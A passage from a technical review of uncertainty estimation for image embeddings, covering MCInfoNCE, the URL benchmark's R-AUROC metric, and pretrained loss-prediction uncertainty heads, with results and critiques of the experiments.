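This probably isn't the whole explanation, because on the ambiguous data the error was lower with 16 samples (4.6) than in the main run with 512 (6.2). The pairs also contain less information about high concentrations. In the three-dimensional example, doubling $\kappa$ from 16 to 32 raises an image's factor with itself by more than half, from 11.4 to 17.8. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the factor only from 28.6 to 33.3, because the spread between partners then outweighs the spread of the images. A large error in a high $\kappa$ therefore increases the encoder's loss very little.

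Kirchhof and colleagues also improved the results by selecting training settings based on the rank correlation with the true $\kappa$, although on a separate random process. Using the true value of $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ worked best, and letting the encoder learn it made the predictions worse. Training the directions first and the concentrations afterwards also helped, probably because the concentrations affect the loss much less.

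The method still worked fairly well when other assumptions were wrong. When the true posteriors were Gaussians scaled back onto the sphere, the rank correlation between true and predicted spread was 0.70, compared with 0.75 for von Mises-Fisher posteriors. With Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak, it was 0.66, but the predicted concentrations rose to about 2,000. When the true space had ten dimensions, encoders with 8 to 32 dimensions still reached a rank correlation of at least 0.6.

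Results got considerably worse when the true space had 40 or more dimensions. Kirchhof and colleagues suspect that the way they generated pairs was the cause, since other losses had the same problem. They may well be right, but embeddings in practice have hundreds of dimensions, and the test doesn't show whether MCInfoNCE recovers uncertainties at that size.

### Hedged embeddings and the kernel on the same test

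Kirchhof and colleagues ran two other losses on the ambiguous data. InfoNCE with the expected likelihood kernel in place of cosine similarity ordered the concentrations better than MCInfoNCE did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, although no theorem covers it. Its concentration estimates were less accurate than MCInfoNCE's, with an error of 21.7.

Hedged instance embeddings scored −0.02, no better than guessing, and some of the concentrations were extremely large. The mean directions were still reasonable, with a rank correlation of 0.82. However, Kirchhof and colleagues had adapted the method that Oh and colleagues published, moving it onto the sphere. They also left out the KL term because the other losses received no prior information about $\kappa$. Omitting it could explain part of the failure.

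They also trained a point encoder with ordinary InfoNCE. It ordered the similarities between images as well as MCInfoNCE did, but it placed all the embeddings too close together, with an error of 0.83 in the cosine similarities, compared with 0.04 for MCInfoNCE. So ignoring ambiguity leaves out the embeddings' uncertainty and can also distort the distances between them.

### Results on photographs

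For real images, Kirchhof and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has many annotations per photograph. To bring the ambiguity into the training data, they drew a class for the reference image from its annotators' votes at every training step, then chose a positive partner with the same class and negatives from other classes. If 70% of annotators saw a cat and 30% a dog, the photograph was paired with cats 70% of the time and dogs 30%.

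Without a true $\kappa$ to compare with, they used two substitutes. One was the entropy of the annotators' votes. The other was the amount of each test photograph that they had cropped away, since a smaller crop contains less information. These are the rank correlations with the predicted uncertainty, next to those from the artificial data:

| Loss | Known $\kappa$ | Annotator entropy | Crop size |
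|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged embeddings | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

The order of the methods changes almost completely on photographs. The kernel drops from first to last, while hedged embeddings go from useless to matching MCInfoNCE. A method's ability to recover a known posterior evidently does not predict how well it does there, at least not with these substitutes.

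One likely reason is that the two experiments computed $\kappa$ differently. On the artificial data, a separate, randomly initialized network produced it. On CIFAR-10H, it was the length of the output vector from an encoder already trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Ordinary point encoders also tend to produce shorter vectors for badly cropped or ambiguous pictures, so some of the correlation may have existed before any of the three losses was applied. Kirchhof and colleagues trained a point encoder with InfoNCE on the same data but did not report the correlation for its vector length, so it is hard to say how much MCInfoNCE contributed.

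Kirchhof argues in his thesis that the uncertainties come from a network with random initial weights, so no earlier bias can explain them. His argument holds for the artificial data but not for the photographs.

The crop correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 also partly reflect how the encoder was selected, even though the final test used other photographs. Kirchhof and colleagues tested the encoder after every 16 batches, of 8,192 in total, and kept the version whose $\kappa$ correlated best with crop size on validation images. They chose this criterion because it needs no annotations. Kirchhof later wrote that it is easy to cheat on tests of this kind with an overspecialised method. The correlation with annotator entropy is better evidence because it played no part in choosing the version.

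A value of 0.29 is modest, though ties in annotator entropy make a perfect score impossible here too. The uncertainty still helped predict errors. As Kirchhof and colleagues removed the photographs with the lowest $\kappa$, Recall@1 on the rest rose steadily, apart from some noise.

The learned uncertainty correlated with annotator entropy even when each photograph had only one label instead of several votes. The correlation was 0.24 with the majority label from CIFAR-10H and 0.28 with the original CIFAR-10 labels. Presumably the encoder learns from photographs that look alike but have different labels. Adding the uncertainty did not make the embeddings worse, since Recall@1 was 86.3% with MCInfoNCE and 85.8% with InfoNCE.

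### When a wider distribution means a clearer image

A loss that resembles MCInfoNCE can give the opposite result. In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) also apply InfoNCE to points sampled from predicted distributions, but they add a KL term that pulls every distribution towards the uniform distribution on the sphere. They derive the loss from a bound that, for a fixed model of the data, is maximized when the predicted distribution matches the true posterior.

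On CIFAR-10H, however, photographs that annotators disagreed about more got smaller variances. Jeong and colleagues interpret a large variance as a sign that an image is typical, and a small one as a sign that it is unusual. Variance has the same reversed meaning in An and colleagues' maximum-entropy bottleneck, but there it follows from the design.

The variances may also be a poor measure of spread in this case. The method draws a point from a Gaussian and then scales it to length one, so the spread on the sphere also depends on the length of the mean. A standard deviation of 1 around a mean of length 10 covers an angle of roughly 0.1 radians, while a smaller standard deviation of 0.5 around a mean of length 2 covers a wider angle of about 0.25 radians. Jeong and colleagues compare annotator entropy with the variances alone, so photographs with small variances could still have the wider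 distributions on the sphere.

### One peak for two readings

The theorem does not cover the standard example of an ambiguous image, because it assumes a von Mises-Fisher posterior, which has only one peak. If the half-hidden number could only be a 17 or a 47, its posterior has two peaks.

Suppose the two readings are equally likely, lie 120 degrees apart on a sphere in three dimensions, and each have a very tight peak. The maximum-likelihood von Mises-Fisher fit to this posterior is centred halfway between them and has $\kappa = 1.8$. It is so broad that the image would rightly count as very uncertain, but its density is about 2.5 times as high at the midpoint as at either true reading.

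In a high-dimensional space, the midpoint can be empty, so the two readings can still be its nearest neighbours. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that latent vectors cover the sphere evenly. Some scene then lies at the midpoint, and the encoder ranks it as the most likely answer.

A related limit is that the distribution is equally wide in all directions. A silhouette may show an object's outline clearly but reveal almost nothing about its depth, and a single $\kappa$ has to describe the uncertainty about both. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore expect the von Mises-Fisher distribution to suit damage that affects all latent factors equally.

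*Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) examines what happens when a von Mises-Fisher distribution is fitted to a true distribution of another shape. If the true distribution is symmetric around an axis and there is a single best fit, the fit has the correct axis. But for one family of distributions, beyond a certain parameter value, several fits are equally good when the concentration is held fixed, and none has the correct axis. The paper measures fit differently from MCInfoNCE, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it shows that fitting a distribution of the wrong shape can get even the direction wrong.

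Kirchhof and colleagues left posteriors with several peaks to future work. The first step of their proof would still hold for these, because it makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. Kirchhof says in his thesis that they could have extended the work to mixtures, but that working out the special cases would have taken a long time and yielded little insight.

The third step needs a new argument, though, because the factor of an image with itself determines $\kappa$ only when the image has one peak. In the earlier example with $\kappa_{\text{pos}} = 20$, an image with two peaks of concentration 100, 120 degrees apart, has a factor of 14.3 with itself, and so does an image with one peak of concentration 22. They can be distinguished only by their factors with other images. The two-peaked image has a factor of about 14 with a clear 17, while a one-peaked image centred midway between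 the two peaks has a factor of about 0.16.

With ideal data, the pairs would contain enough information to recover an ambiguous image's posterior. Suppose the data included a perfectly clear image for every latent vector. Only a perfectly clear image reaches the maximum factor of 40 with itself, so we could tell from the pair frequencies which images are clear and, from their factors with each other, where they lie. An ambiguous image's factors with all the clear ones would then give its posterior, smoothed by the known spread between partners. This smoothing is mathematically reversible, and an encoder that can output any shape would have to match the recovered posterior. Real data contain neither a complete set of clear images nor exact frequencies, and the smoothing makes nearby peaks hard to separate.

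### Extensions since 2023

Most later theorems relax other assumptions and still recover points. The paper *InfoNCE* (2024) criticises the assumption that positive partners vary equally in all directions. Changing the colours of a photograph, for example, alters some latent factors a lot but leaves the class unchanged. The paper's loss, AnInfoNCE, provably recovers the latent vectors when partners vary by different amounts in different directions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it recovered more of the latent factors, but classification accuracy was somewhat lower. MCInfoNCE also assumes equal variation, so the criticism applies to it too. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) studies what happens when partners vary too little for the loss alone to determine the geometry of the latent space, and how the encoder's architecture can compensate.

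*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) extends recovery to methods that use no negatives, including a version with von Mises-Fisher distributions. In that version, the distribution describes how well one latent vector predicts another, and the encoder still maps each input to a single point.

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, come closer to addressing noisy inputs. They consider a signal that changes partly at random over time, such as the position of an object, and observations that also contain irrelevant noise. They prove that training can separate the two and recover the signal up to an affine map. But their strongest assumption is that the observations preserve all the information about the signal that its context provides. The signal is then an exact function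 of the embedding, so the proof does not cover an image whose digit is hidden.

For scientific simulators, *Embed and Emulate* (2024) proves that InfoNCE can recover the posterior over the simulator settings that could have produced a given output, if that posterior belongs to a family that the encoders can express. The researcher chooses the settings and knows them during training, so anyone can check the learned uncertainty against them, but embeddings of photographs have no such record of true values.

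The result closest to the 17/47 problem comes from outside contrastive training. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) considers models that generate data by passing a latent vector through a piecewise linear function, which can give the same output for several latent vectors. With $|z|$, for instance, an observation of 2 could come from $z = 2$ or $z = -2$, so the posterior covers two separate points. Wu proves that if the latent vectors follow a mixture of Gaussians and some further conditions hold, the distribution of the data determines the posterior up to an affine map, even when the posterior covers several points.

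Recovering the latent space up to an affine map is a weaker guarantee than recovering it up to a rotation, because an affine map can stretch the space. The width of a posterior therefore has no absolute meaning, although the map preserves the number of peaks and their probabilities. The theorem also requires the latent vector to have as many dimensions as the observation, but a photograph usually has far more pixels than latent factors.

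Wu does not claim to have a way of estimating the posterior from a finite dataset, and a numerical example suggests this could be hard. One of the conditions is that no affine map other than the identity leaves the latent distribution unchanged. As the example came closer to violating this condition, the number of observations needed to tell the true function from a wrong one rose from 29 to 29,211.

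## The URL benchmark: checking a latent uncertainty against observable errors

The MCInfoNCE tests on photographs used annotator votes and crop size as substitutes for the true uncertainty, and both have drawbacks. Annotator votes are scarce because somebody has to collect them for every dataset. CIFAR-10H alone took about half a million annotations.

Cropping tests need no annotators, but a network could pass them by learning to recognise magnified pictures, without learning anything about blur or awkward camera angles. Kirchhof also considers these tests saturated. With one encoder, the expected likelihood kernel gave a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the original 99% of the time, even on datasets not used in training, so a better method could barely score higher.

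In 2023, Kirchhof and Mucsányi proposed a test that needs only class labels, the Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning (URL) benchmark.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

The benchmark starts from a view in decision theory that an uncertainty score should predict the loss from a decision. If a model predicts a number and the loss is squared error, the expected loss of the best prediction is the variance. In classification, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the probability of being wrong.

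An encoder's decision is its embedding. Kirchhof and Mucsányi embed all test images and find each one's nearest neighbour. The loss is 0 if the neighbour has the same class and 1 if it doesn't, so the average loss is one minus Recall@1. An image's expected loss is the probability that its nearest neighbour has a different class, and a good uncertainty score $u(x)$ should rise with that probability. This definition uses no latent vector or posterior, so anyone with a labelled dataset can compute the loss.

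R-AUROC measures how well the score orders the images. If $W$ is the set of images with a wrong neighbour and $R$ the set with a right one, then

$$\text{R-AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in R} \mathbb{1}[u(x_i) > u(x_j)]$$

with a tie counting as one half. Suppose three images with right neighbours have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two with wrong neighbours have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. This gives six pairs. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three scores in $R$, while 0.5 is higher than 0.1 and 0.2 but not 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so R-AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

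Even a perfect uncertainty score would usually have an R-AUROC well below 1. Suppose half the images have a 20% chance of a wrong neighbour, the other half have a 60% chance, and the score separates the two halves exactly. Some low-risk images will still have wrong neighbours and some high-risk images will have right ones, so R-AUROC is about 0.71.

Kirchhof and Mucsányi considered testing calibration instead, meaning whether a stated error probability of 30% corresponds to errors 30% of the time. They rejected this because nobody can know the error rate on a new dataset before seeing its classes. Calibration also has a trivial solution. If 47% of all neighbours are wrong, a model that outputs 47% for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its R-AUROC is 0.5 because its output doesn't show which images are more likely to have a wrong neighbour.

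The measure does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A neighbour can be wrong because the photograph is blurred or because the encoder never learned to distinguish two species of warbler. A method could therefore estimate aleatoric uncertainty perfectly and still score poorly if most errors come from the encoder's limited training.

### Eleven methods, two encoders, three datasets

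Kirchhof and Mucsányi reimplemented eleven methods:

| Method | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Entropy of the probabilities for the ImageNet classes |
| InfoNCE | Inverse length of the embedding before scaling |
| MCInfoNCE | $1/\kappa$ from an added network |
| Expected likelihood kernel | $1/\kappa$ from an added network |
| Non-isotropic von Mises-Fisher | $1/\kappa$ from an added network |
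| Hedged instance embeddings | Spread from an added network |
| HET-XL, a classifier that predicts a covariance matrix in the embedding space | Determinant of the matrix, or class entropy |
| Loss prediction | Classification loss predicted by an added network |
| SNGP, a classifier with a Gaussian process as its last layer | Class entropy |
| Ensemble of ten classifier heads | Class entropy, or disagreement between the heads |
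| MC dropout, ten runs with random parts of the network switched off | Class entropy, or disagreement between the runs |

They combined each method with two encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer ViT-Medium, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Every model started from weights already trained on ImageNet-1k and was trained for another 32 passes through that dataset. The whole study took 3.2 years of GPU time.

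The test images came from three datasets with finer classes than ImageNet's, covering 100 bird species, 98 car models and more than 11,000 products sold online. None of the tested models had trained on any of them. Results are averages over the three datasets and three training runs.

Two of the methods differ enough from their originals to affect the comparison. A deep ensemble normally consists of separately trained networks, but the ten heads here share one encoder to save computing time. If the encoder misplaces an image, all ten heads receive the same misplaced embedding, so their outputs are likely to agree despite the error.

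The benchmark dropped the KL term from hedged instance embeddings, as the earlier MCInfoNCE experiments had, and also changed the loss for non-matching pairs. The original penalty is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted match probability, and the benchmark uses $\log p$. The gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is $p$ for the original and $1-p$ for the replacement. A non-matching pair that the model considers a 99% match therefore gets a gradient of 0.01 instead of 0.99. Kirchhof and Mucsányi report that the change made training more stable, but it gives the largest gradients to pairs that are already far apart, so the benchmark results are weak evidence about the method in its original form.

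### Results on new classes

MCInfoNCE had the best average R-AUROC at 0.569, and loss prediction was almost the same at 0.568, where random guessing gives 0.5. So if we randomly pick one image whose nearest neighbour is wrong and one whose nearest neighbour is correct, even the best method gives the first image the higher uncertainty only about 57% of the time.

For comparison, Kirchhof and Mucsányi trained a ResNet-50 classifier on half of the images from the test classes and used its class entropy as the score for the other half, reaching 0.68. The best method without such training improved on chance by a little over a third as much. Kirchhof calls 0.68 a loose bound because the classifier was trained on the test classes, separately for each dataset.

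The best methods' advantage was small in practical terms. In a further experiment, an ordinary classifier matched their R-AUROC after training on about two labelled images per class, or 200 photographs for the birds. Most of the pretrained models also improved with a few labels, but the results varied a lot between runs.

The embeddings transferred much better than the uncertainties. Among the ResNet-50 models, the best Recall@1 without training on the test classes was 48%, and training on them raised it only to 54%.

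The best method depended on the encoder. MCInfoNCE did best with ResNet-50, on both R-AUROC and Recall@1, but poorly with ViT-Medium. The expected likelihood kernel scored decently with both. Loss prediction was strongest with ViT-Medium, where its Recall@1 of 53% was also close to the highest, the 57% of the non-isotropic von Mises-Fisher method. Kirchhof and Mucsányi therefore consider loss prediction the best method overall.

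Ensembles, class entropy and the length of InfoNCE's embedding vectors all transferred poorly. Draganov and colleagues found that InfoNCE's vector length tracked classification accuracy, but largely on the kinds of images their encoders had trained on.

In a separate test, Kirchhof and Mucsányi mixed ImageNet photographs with equal numbers from the target datasets and checked whether the target photographs had higher uncertainty. Class entropy and vector length did well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for vector length, while the methods that predict a variance or a loss directly did worse. Unfamiliar images tend to get short embeddings, whose dot product with every class vector is near zero, so the softmax gives all classes similar probabilities and the entropy is high. This suggests that both scores mostly measure how unfamiliar an image is, which is of little help when every image in the dataset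 is unfamiliar.

The ranking of the methods also changed when Kirchhof and Mucsányi computed R-AUROC on the mixed data, where HET-XL and SNGP did well. ImageNet photographs have fewer wrong neighbours than the other images, so a score that only separates the two groups still ranks many pairs correctly. A search engine that receives both familiar and unfamiliar images might therefore need a different method from one that works only on a new collection.

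The poor result for class entropy may also be specific to training on ImageNet-1k. When Kirchhof and colleagues used a classifier with 21,000 classes in 2024, its entropy scored 0.608 on birds, 0.591 on products and 0.554 on cars. The average of 0.584 is higher than that of any method in the 2023 comparison, though the encoder also differed.

### Choosing a model without target labels

Most models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, whose classes they were trained on. But across all methods and settings, the rank correlation between R-AUROC on ImageNet and on the target datasets was 0.09, so picking the model with the best uncertainty estimates on its training classes would be hardly better for new data than picking at random.

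A cropping test on ImageNet was more informative. Kirchhof and Mucsányi measured how often each model gave a cropped photograph a higher uncertainty than the original. This share had a rank correlation of 0.54 with R-AUROC on the target datasets, and ranking the models by it gave nearly the same order on ImageNet as on the target datasets.

Cropping is therefore useful for rejecting bad models, but it is a poor final measure. One kernel method recognised 99% of the crops, yet no method in the same comparison had an average R-AUROC above 0.569. Recognising that part of a picture is missing is evidently much easier than predicting whether its embedding is in the wrong place. Optimising a model for the cropping test would probably weaken the correlation that makes the test useful.

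### The trade-off with embedding quality

The learning rate, temperature and other settings that gave the best uncertainty estimates often did not give the best embeddings. Kirchhof and Mucsányi did about a dozen runs for each of the 22 combinations of method and encoder. In 15 of the 22, R-AUROC and Recall@1 were negatively correlated across these runs.

The count is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a coin toss decided the sign of each correlation, 15 or more of the 22 would be negative about 7% of the time. A correlation from a dozen runs is also imprecise.

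Comparing only the best setting for R-AUROC with the best one for Recall@1 gives a similar count, with large trade-offs in 14 of the 22 combinations. But the two methods of counting can give different results for a single combination. For hedged instance embeddings with ViT-Medium, choosing the setting with the best R-AUROC over the one with the best Recall@1 lowered Recall@1 by 21 percentage points and raised R-AUROC by only 0.01. Yet across all runs of this combination, the two measures were positively correlated.

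The trade-off does not seem inevitable, since loss prediction came close to the best result on both measures. The 2024 work on pretrained uncertainties traced the trade-off, at least for loss prediction, to conflicting training signals and removed the conflict.

### Agreement with human disagreement

To check whether R-AUROC measures more than a technical property of nearest neighbours, Kirchhof and Mucsányi used five datasets with several annotations per image from the benchmark by Schmarje and colleagues. Two are CIFAR-10H and the pigs' tails, and the other three contain photographs of animals on the seabed, pecking injuries in turkeys, and plants.

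A model's agreement with the annotators is the rank correlation between its uncertainty scores and the entropy of the annotators' votes. Models with a higher R-AUROC tended to agree better with the annotators, and across models the rank correlation between R-AUROC and this agreement was 0.80. The corresponding correlation for the cropping test was 0.71.

The 0.80 correlation is measured across models. R-AUROC ranks them in nearly the same order as annotator votes would, so it can replace the votes when deciding which of two models is better. Even the best model's uncertainty could still correlate only weakly with human disagreement across images. The comparison also includes badly tuned models, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach.

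Some of the agreement between the two measures may come from the labels. Both measures used the same five datasets, and an image that annotators dispute often has an unreliable label. If four of seven people give a pig's tail one grade and three give it another, its nearest neighbour could easily count as wrong even if the embedding is well placed. A model that gives disputed images high uncertainty would score better on both measures. On datasets of cars, for example, where each image has a definite model name, R-AUROC might track annotator disagreement less closely.

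### Tuning, labels and ranking

Kirchhof and Mucsányi describe the test as zero-shot, and they trained no model's weights on the target datasets. But they did use labels from those datasets to choose each method's settings and when to stop training. The labels came from classes that were not in the test, such as 50 bird species separate from the 100 test species. A user with no labels couldn't do this, and ImageNet performance would be no substitute, given the correlation of 0.09, so their results would likely be somewhat worse than the published averages. The search also ran for only ten rounds per method, which may have been too few for SNGP because it has many settings.

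R-AUROC also depends on the class labels, even when the embeddings and scores stay the same. In the example with five images, suppose the image with score 0.5 shows one species of warbler and its neighbour shows another. If the dataset labelled both simply as "warbler", this neighbour would count as right, and the one remaining error would have the highest score. R-AUROC would rise from 5/6 to 1. If the broader labels instead made the neighbour of the image with score 0.9 count as right, R-AUROC would fall to 0.5.

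An image's nearest neighbour can be wrong because of where another image was embedded. A sharp photograph counts as an error if a blurred picture of something else lands closest to it, even though the sharp photograph's own embedding may be well placed. Conversely, two equally blurred photographs of one product may be each other's nearest neighbours and count as correct. The score $u(x)$ depends on one image alone, so it cannot account for either case.

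R-AUROC is also hard to compare between encoders, because each encoder's uncertainty is judged against its own errors. An encoder that misplaces every black-and-white photograph makes errors that are easy to predict, so it could have a higher R-AUROC than a much better encoder that makes a few subtle errors. Kirchhof and Mucsányi therefore report Recall@1 next to R-AUROC, and during tuning they excluded models with a Recall@1 below 10%.

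R-AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not mean the scores can be read as error probabilities. To reject every query with more than a 20% risk of error, a search engine's operators still need labelled examples from their own collection to find the right threshold. Kirchhof and Mucsányi accept this and leave the calibration to the user. They also argue that a misplaced embedding harms every later task, which is a stronger claim than the nearest-neighbour test can support.

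### Later uses and other tests

In 2024, Kirchhof and colleagues raised the average on the birds, cars and products to 0.608. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to satellite and aerial images in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, but gave no scores for those three datasets. They first had to change the measure because one such image can show forest, farmland and water at once, so two images rarely have exactly the same classes.

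Their replacement for Recall@1 has several versions. The most lenient counts a neighbour as right if it shares at least one class with the image, and a stricter one requires it to contain all of the image's classes. Another measures the proportion of the neighbour's classes that match. For images with a class label for every pixel, further versions compare classes patch by patch, so two images with the same land cover in different places count as different.

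AUROC requires each outcome to be either right or wrong, so it does not apply to a proportion such as two thirds. Kondylatos and colleagues instead use the coefficient of predictive ability, which extends AUROC to graded outcomes and equals it when there are only two possible outcomes. The lenient version was hard to interpret on some datasets because nearly every neighbour shared at least one class, leaving very few errors to predict.

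Other recent studies test uncertainty against retrieval errors differently, so their numbers can't be compared with R-AUROC. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) groups queries by level of uncertainty and checks whether Recall@1 falls steadily as uncertainty rises. *Through the Lens of Doubt* (2025) deals with recognising places from photographs and reports an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.92 for its best score. Random guessing on that measure scores the share of positive cases rather than 0.5, so how good 0.92 is depends on how often the system is right.

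*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) compares ways of altering images. Alterations with higher ensemble uncertainty caused more retrieval failures, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The correlation is across kinds of alteration, not individual photographs, so it doesn't contradict the poor results for ensembles in the URL benchmark.

*Var-JEPA* (2026) uses simulated data in which the ambiguity of every item is known. The method's latent uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.95 with the true ambiguity on two datasets, better than four alternatives computed from the same frozen embeddings. But MC dropout and deep ensembles did better on a measure of how quickly the error rate falls as a system rejects its most uncertain items. Presumably their uncertainty estimates also reflect the classifier's weaknesses, which cause errors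 on unambiguous items. Ranking methods by prediction errors, as the URL benchmark does, can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how well they measure ambiguity.

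## Pretrained visual uncertainties, and their transfer to satellite images

Loss prediction was the best method overall in the URL benchmark and is one of the simplest. A small network, called the uncertainty head, takes an image's embedding and predicts the main model's loss on that image. In 2024, Kirchhof and colleagues made this an add-on for pretrained encoders. They trained uncertainty heads on ImageNet-21k and released them for use on other image collections without further training.

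### Two objectives for one encoder

The idea comes from active learning, where researchers have many unlabelled images but can pay for only a few labels. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small network to an image model and trained it to predict the model's loss. Annotators then labelled the images with the highest predicted loss first.

The version in the URL benchmark trains the encoder $e$, the classifier and the uncertainty head $u$ together. If $\ell$ is the classification loss for image $x$, the combined loss is

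$$\mathcal{L} = \ell + \big(u(e(x)) - \ell\big)^2$$

Training treats the $\ell$ in the second term as a fixed number, but this term still changes the encoder, because $u$ depends on the embedding. The gradient with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_e\, \ell + 2(u - \ell)\,\nabla_e\, u$$

If an image has a loss of 2 and the head predicts only 0.5, the second part is $-3\nabla_e u$, so a training step moves the embedding towards places where the head predicts higher losses. The first part moves it in roughly the opposite direction, towards the clear images of its class, where losses are low. The two parts can agree when the head predicts too high a loss, but on balance the combined training damaged the encoder. In a run on ImageNet-1k that Kirchhof and colleagues plot, the earlier method would have had to stop after about 12 passes through the data.

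They solve this by stopping the gradient at the embedding. The head still takes the embedding as input, but the second term now updates only the head. With this change, the head improved until the end of training, and the classifier was unaffected. However, the head can use only the signs of ambiguity that the encoder already stores in the embedding.

### The algorithm and its cost

Since the head no longer influences the encoder, training can be split into separate steps:

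1. Take a pretrained encoder with its classifier and freeze both.
2. Run the training images through the encoder, including all the random crops and colour changes for every planned pass, and store the embeddings.
3. Compute the classifier's loss for each stored embedding.
4. Train the head on pairs of embeddings, so that the one with the larger loss gets the higher score.
5. For a new image, output the score $u(e(x))$ along with the embedding.

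Storing the embeddings made training up to 180 times faster. For a large Vision Transformer, seven passes through ImageNet-21k took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 18 days for the earlier method. The shorter time does not include computing the embeddings, so the saving is greatest for someone who trains several heads on the same encoder. Seven passes produce about 92 million embeddings. At 1,024 32-bit numbers each, they take up roughly 380 gigabytes.

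Step 4 uses a ranking loss from Yoo and Kweon. With $s = 1$ if the first image has the larger classification loss and $s = -1$ otherwise, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m - s\,[u(e(x_1)) - u(e(x_2))]\big)$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.1. (The formula printed in the 2024 paper has a sign error that would reverse the order, but the text describes this version.) If the image with the larger loss has a score of 0.50 and the other has 0.45, the gap is 0.05 too small, and training pushes the scores apart.

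Yoo and Kweon first tried squared error, but it failed because the main model's losses shrink during training, and the network predicting them mostly learned to follow the shrinking scale. Freezing the classifier removes this problem, but Kirchhof and colleagues still dropped the scale because a user might later retrain the model with a loss of a different size. A head fitted to the old scale would then produce large, harmful gradients.

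Researchers have used the same design outside image recognition. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) trains heads on language models to detect false claims in their output. The models are frozen, so the text they generate is unchanged. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a head on a frozen robot controller predicts the error in the robot's next movements.

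### Results on new photographs

The changes improved the embeddings more clearly than the uncertainty estimates. On the URL benchmark's images of birds, cars and products, Recall@1 rose by 6.5 percentage points when the uncertainty objective stopped affecting the encoder. R-AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty score predicts wrong nearest neighbours, rose by 0.021, less than the variation of 0.030 between training runs. It rose by a further 0.028 with the move from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, but the encoder also changed.

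Kirchhof and colleagues then tested the head on twelve datasets that had played no part in its training. They compared it with the entropy of the original classifier's probabilities for the roughly 21,000 ImageNet classes:

| Dataset | Uncertainty head | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (training data) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
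| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Describable Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| Birds | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Online products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| Cars | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Treeversity (plants) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| Street View House Numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |

The head did better than chance on eleven of the twelve datasets. It failed on house numbers, where telling digits apart has little to do with recognising ImageNet's objects. But class entropy did almost as well, averaging 0.648 against the head's 0.652. The head was ahead on seven datasets and behind on five.

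A theorem helps explain why the two are so close. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loss predictor can beat a classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the classifier's probabilities are systematically wrong. For example, suppose a two-class classifier gives the first class a probability of 70% for every image in a group, and 70% of the images belong to that class. With squared error, the classifier's own estimate of its average loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If half of the images are blurred, and 50% of the blurred images but 90% of the sharp ones belong to the first class, the true average losses are 0.29 for the blurred images and 0.13 for the sharp ones. A loss predictor that detects blur can output these values, but the classifier could have used the blur to correct its probabilities.

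So a head that reads the same embedding as a good classifier can add little to what the classifier's probabilities already provide. The theorem does not rule out larger gains on new datasets, because it concerns classification loss on familiar data, while R-AUROC measures retrieval errors. The head's main advantage is its small size. With a medium-sized encoder, it has about 0.7 million parameters, compared with 17 million for the layer that computes the class probabilities. The same approach can also predict losses that are not based on class probabilities.

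More elaborate versions brought no clear gain. Kirchhof and colleagues tried larger and smaller heads, a loss that ignored near-ties, and training images with added blur or grey boxes, but R-AUROC on the birds, cars and products stayed between 0.606 and 0.611. Blending pairs of training images reduced R-AUROC from 0.608 to 0.552. The researchers suggest that artificial damage does not resemble the ambiguity in real photographs.

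### One number instead of a distribution

Kirchhof and colleagues considered probabilistic embeddings before choosing loss prediction. They call probabilistic embeddings indirect because the variance is only a by-product of learning to match images, whereas loss prediction trains the uncertainty directly. They say loss prediction scaled better in their initial experiments, but give no figures. It also did better in the URL results, and it needs neither random sampling nor a choice of distribution.

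*ViLU* (2025) found that, on frozen vision-language models, predicting whether an answer is wrong worked better than predicting the loss. This more direct target may be the better choice when only errors matter.

A single score is enough to rank images or reject doubtful ones, but it doesn't show the directions in which an embedding is uncertain. If an image could read 17 or 47, a suitable distribution shows both possibilities, while the score shows only that something is unclear. A search engine can't use the query's score to reorder its results, because the score is the same for every candidate. Merging several photographs of a face by their precision requires variances with a definite scale, but the ranking loss fixes only the order of the scores and a minimum gap between them.

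The score also isn't a measure of distance in the embedding space. Like softmax probabilities, it ignores how different the possible classes are.

### What a predicted loss contains

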